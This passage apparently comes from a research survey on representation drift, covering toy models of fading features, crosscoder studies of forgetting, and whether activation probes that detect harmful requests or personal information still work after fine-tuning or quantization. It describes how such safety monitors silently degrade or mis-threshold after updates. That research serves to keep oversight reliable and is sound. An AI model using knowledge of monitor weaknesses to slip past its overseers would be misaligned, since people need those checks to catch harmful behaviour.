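| First fades by half | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second turns toward first | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 1 | 0.6 |
| First fades, second turns | (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A new reader fully repairs the reading in the second and third rows. A linear reader can sometimes read a feature perfectly even when its vector is not at right angles to all the others, so the condition Masip and colleagues give is too strict. In the fourth row, a reader with weights $(1, -0.75)$ picks up 1 from the first feature and 0 from the second, though its larger weights make it more sensitive to noise. Lost capacity leads to unavoidable interference when the other vectors can combine to produce the first feature's vector, which is common when a layer encodes more features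 than it has units.

Their toy model has feature vectors and a linear reader $w$ that predicts a number $\hat y = w^\top a(x)$. When it trains on a new task with targets $y$, the expected update to a feature vector reduces to

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,\big\langle(\hat y - y)\,f_i\big\rangle\,w,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the angle brackets average over the new task's inputs. A feature that never occurs in the new task does not move. One that occurs there moves along $w$ whenever its presence goes with an error. Old tasks are therefore most at risk when their features keep appearing in new tasks but mean something different there, or nothing at all.

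Simulations with 80 features in 20 units were consistent with this. When all tasks used the same features in the same way, old readers lost 21% of their performance, while fresh readers lost almost nothing. The feature vectors had grown by about 44%, so the old readers received a signal that was too strong. When the features had opposite meanings across tasks, old readers lost 33% and fresh ones 16%. Features that were present but uninformative caused the largest loss for old readers, 36%. Adding readers or layers also increased forgetting.

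Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to look for these effects in a trained network. This variant of the SAE takes in activations from several checkpoints, computes one shared set of feature strengths, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder. A feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint serves as its $\phi_i$, so researchers can follow its direction and length over time. They applied the crosscoder to a small vision transformer trained naively on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. Accuracy on old tasks fell, and the vectors of each task's five most important features became shorter, while their overlap with other features changed little.

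Masip and colleagues then built a new classifier head from the features' current decoder vectors, weighted by their original importance. If misaligned reading had been the only problem, this head should have restored the lost accuracy. It did so for the first task, which shared features with the second, but helped the others only slightly. The researchers conclude that fading caused most of the forgetting.

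The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the new head used fixed importance weights, and a readout trained on labeled images might have recovered more. Fading alone also need not change an answer, since halving every feature halves both class scores and leaves the same class ahead. It does harm when other signals stay strong, or when some of a task's features fade more than others. The crosscoder's features are also approximations, and the paper describes the study as preliminary. In a repeat of the study where the network was not told which task an image came from, the vectors kept more of their length and overlap became more of a problem.

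### Reused probes and dictionaries in language models

Developers routinely fine-tune and compress language models, often while still using a probe trained on an earlier version. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the probes fixed while the models underwent twelve kinds of update. Each probe detected one of four things, such as a harmful request or personal information in a prompt. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe target, update, layer and training sample.

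| Update | Median change in AUC | Share losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| Quantization tuned to activations | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, barely affected the probes. Fine-tuning often damaged them, though how much depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived in a form that the old probes could not detect.

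In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much less damage after heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had been trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

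These findings are compatible. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones. Duan's most stable probes came from the same set, so probes for other targets might have fared worse in Tsatsos's models too.

A probe can also keep working after a rotation for the same reason that a readout can keep working after drift, because movement at right angles to its weights doesn't change its output. Under simple assumptions, a probe that is fully affected by a rotation of $\theta$ keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, which is 82–86% for the reasoning models. The old probes kept 88–98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output.

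There is less evidence on reused SAEs. Tsatsos cites an experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced a chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much of the model's word-prediction performance remained. For Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model kept 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model kept 99.01%. But for an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found reconstructions 7–8% worse across three model families. The old features still mattered in the chat models but activated in different patterns, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its feature labels are no longer accurate.

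The position a probe reads can matter as much as when the probe was trained. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses probes for a text's authorship to compare language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read the positions of the text itself worked nearly as well when transferred between the two versions. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than their base-model counterparts in four of six model families. Information can therefore remain in one part of a model's activity while becoming harder to read in another.

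None of these probe studies establishes drift in the strict sense. Duan's benchmark scores only the probes, and Tsatsos measured no model behavior, so neither shows whether the updated models performed their earlier tasks as well as before.

### Spurious forgetting

In other studies the language model's own performance fell. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) argues that in such cases the model often keeps the knowledge, and only its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, is disrupted. In controlled experiments with synthetic data, the first training steps on a new task were enough to disrupt it. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially reduced the problem in four continual learning settings.

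Evidence that networks can recover lost abilities supports this account. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work that restored such abilities with a different prompt, and work that restored them with brief training on a few old examples. The paper concludes that accuracy measured at a single moment cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

Recovery with a new prompt is stronger evidence that the model retained the old task than recovery after retraining on old examples. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must still have held the missing information unless the prompt supplied it. Retraining does change the weights, and a generally capable model might learn the task quickly from the examples even if it had never seen it before. Giving the same examples to a model that was never trained on the old task would distinguish retained knowledge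 from fast learning, as it did for the image probes of Hess and colleagues.

### Checking a reader after an update

Retesting an old probe matters most after fine-tuning and less after quantization. A probe that has failed may not need new labels. Duan realigned the updated model's activations without using labels, and this repaired all 111 failed cases in the test. The test covered only two fairly small models and one set of updates, so realignment is a sensible first attempt but isn't guaranteed to work.

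Another option is a probe that depends less on the exact code. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of anchor examples. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole code leaves these angles unchanged. After an update, the user runs the anchors through the new model once, without labels. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusal data, probes trained on these angles degraded less than standard ones. They can still fail when the angles themselves differ. In predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, probes trained on other models scored about 53% AUC on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 79%.

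An old alarm threshold can stop working even when AUC is stable, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't change if they all rise together. With the same threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. Resetting the threshold requires labeled examples from the updated model, even if the probe needs no retraining.

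Labels on SAE features need a similar check. Filus and colleagues looked at the nine images that most strongly activated each of several features before and after training on a second task. One feature had responded mainly to green plants, water and bison on grass. After training on the second task and applying the linear map, the images that activated it most strongly also included a girl in a sombrero.
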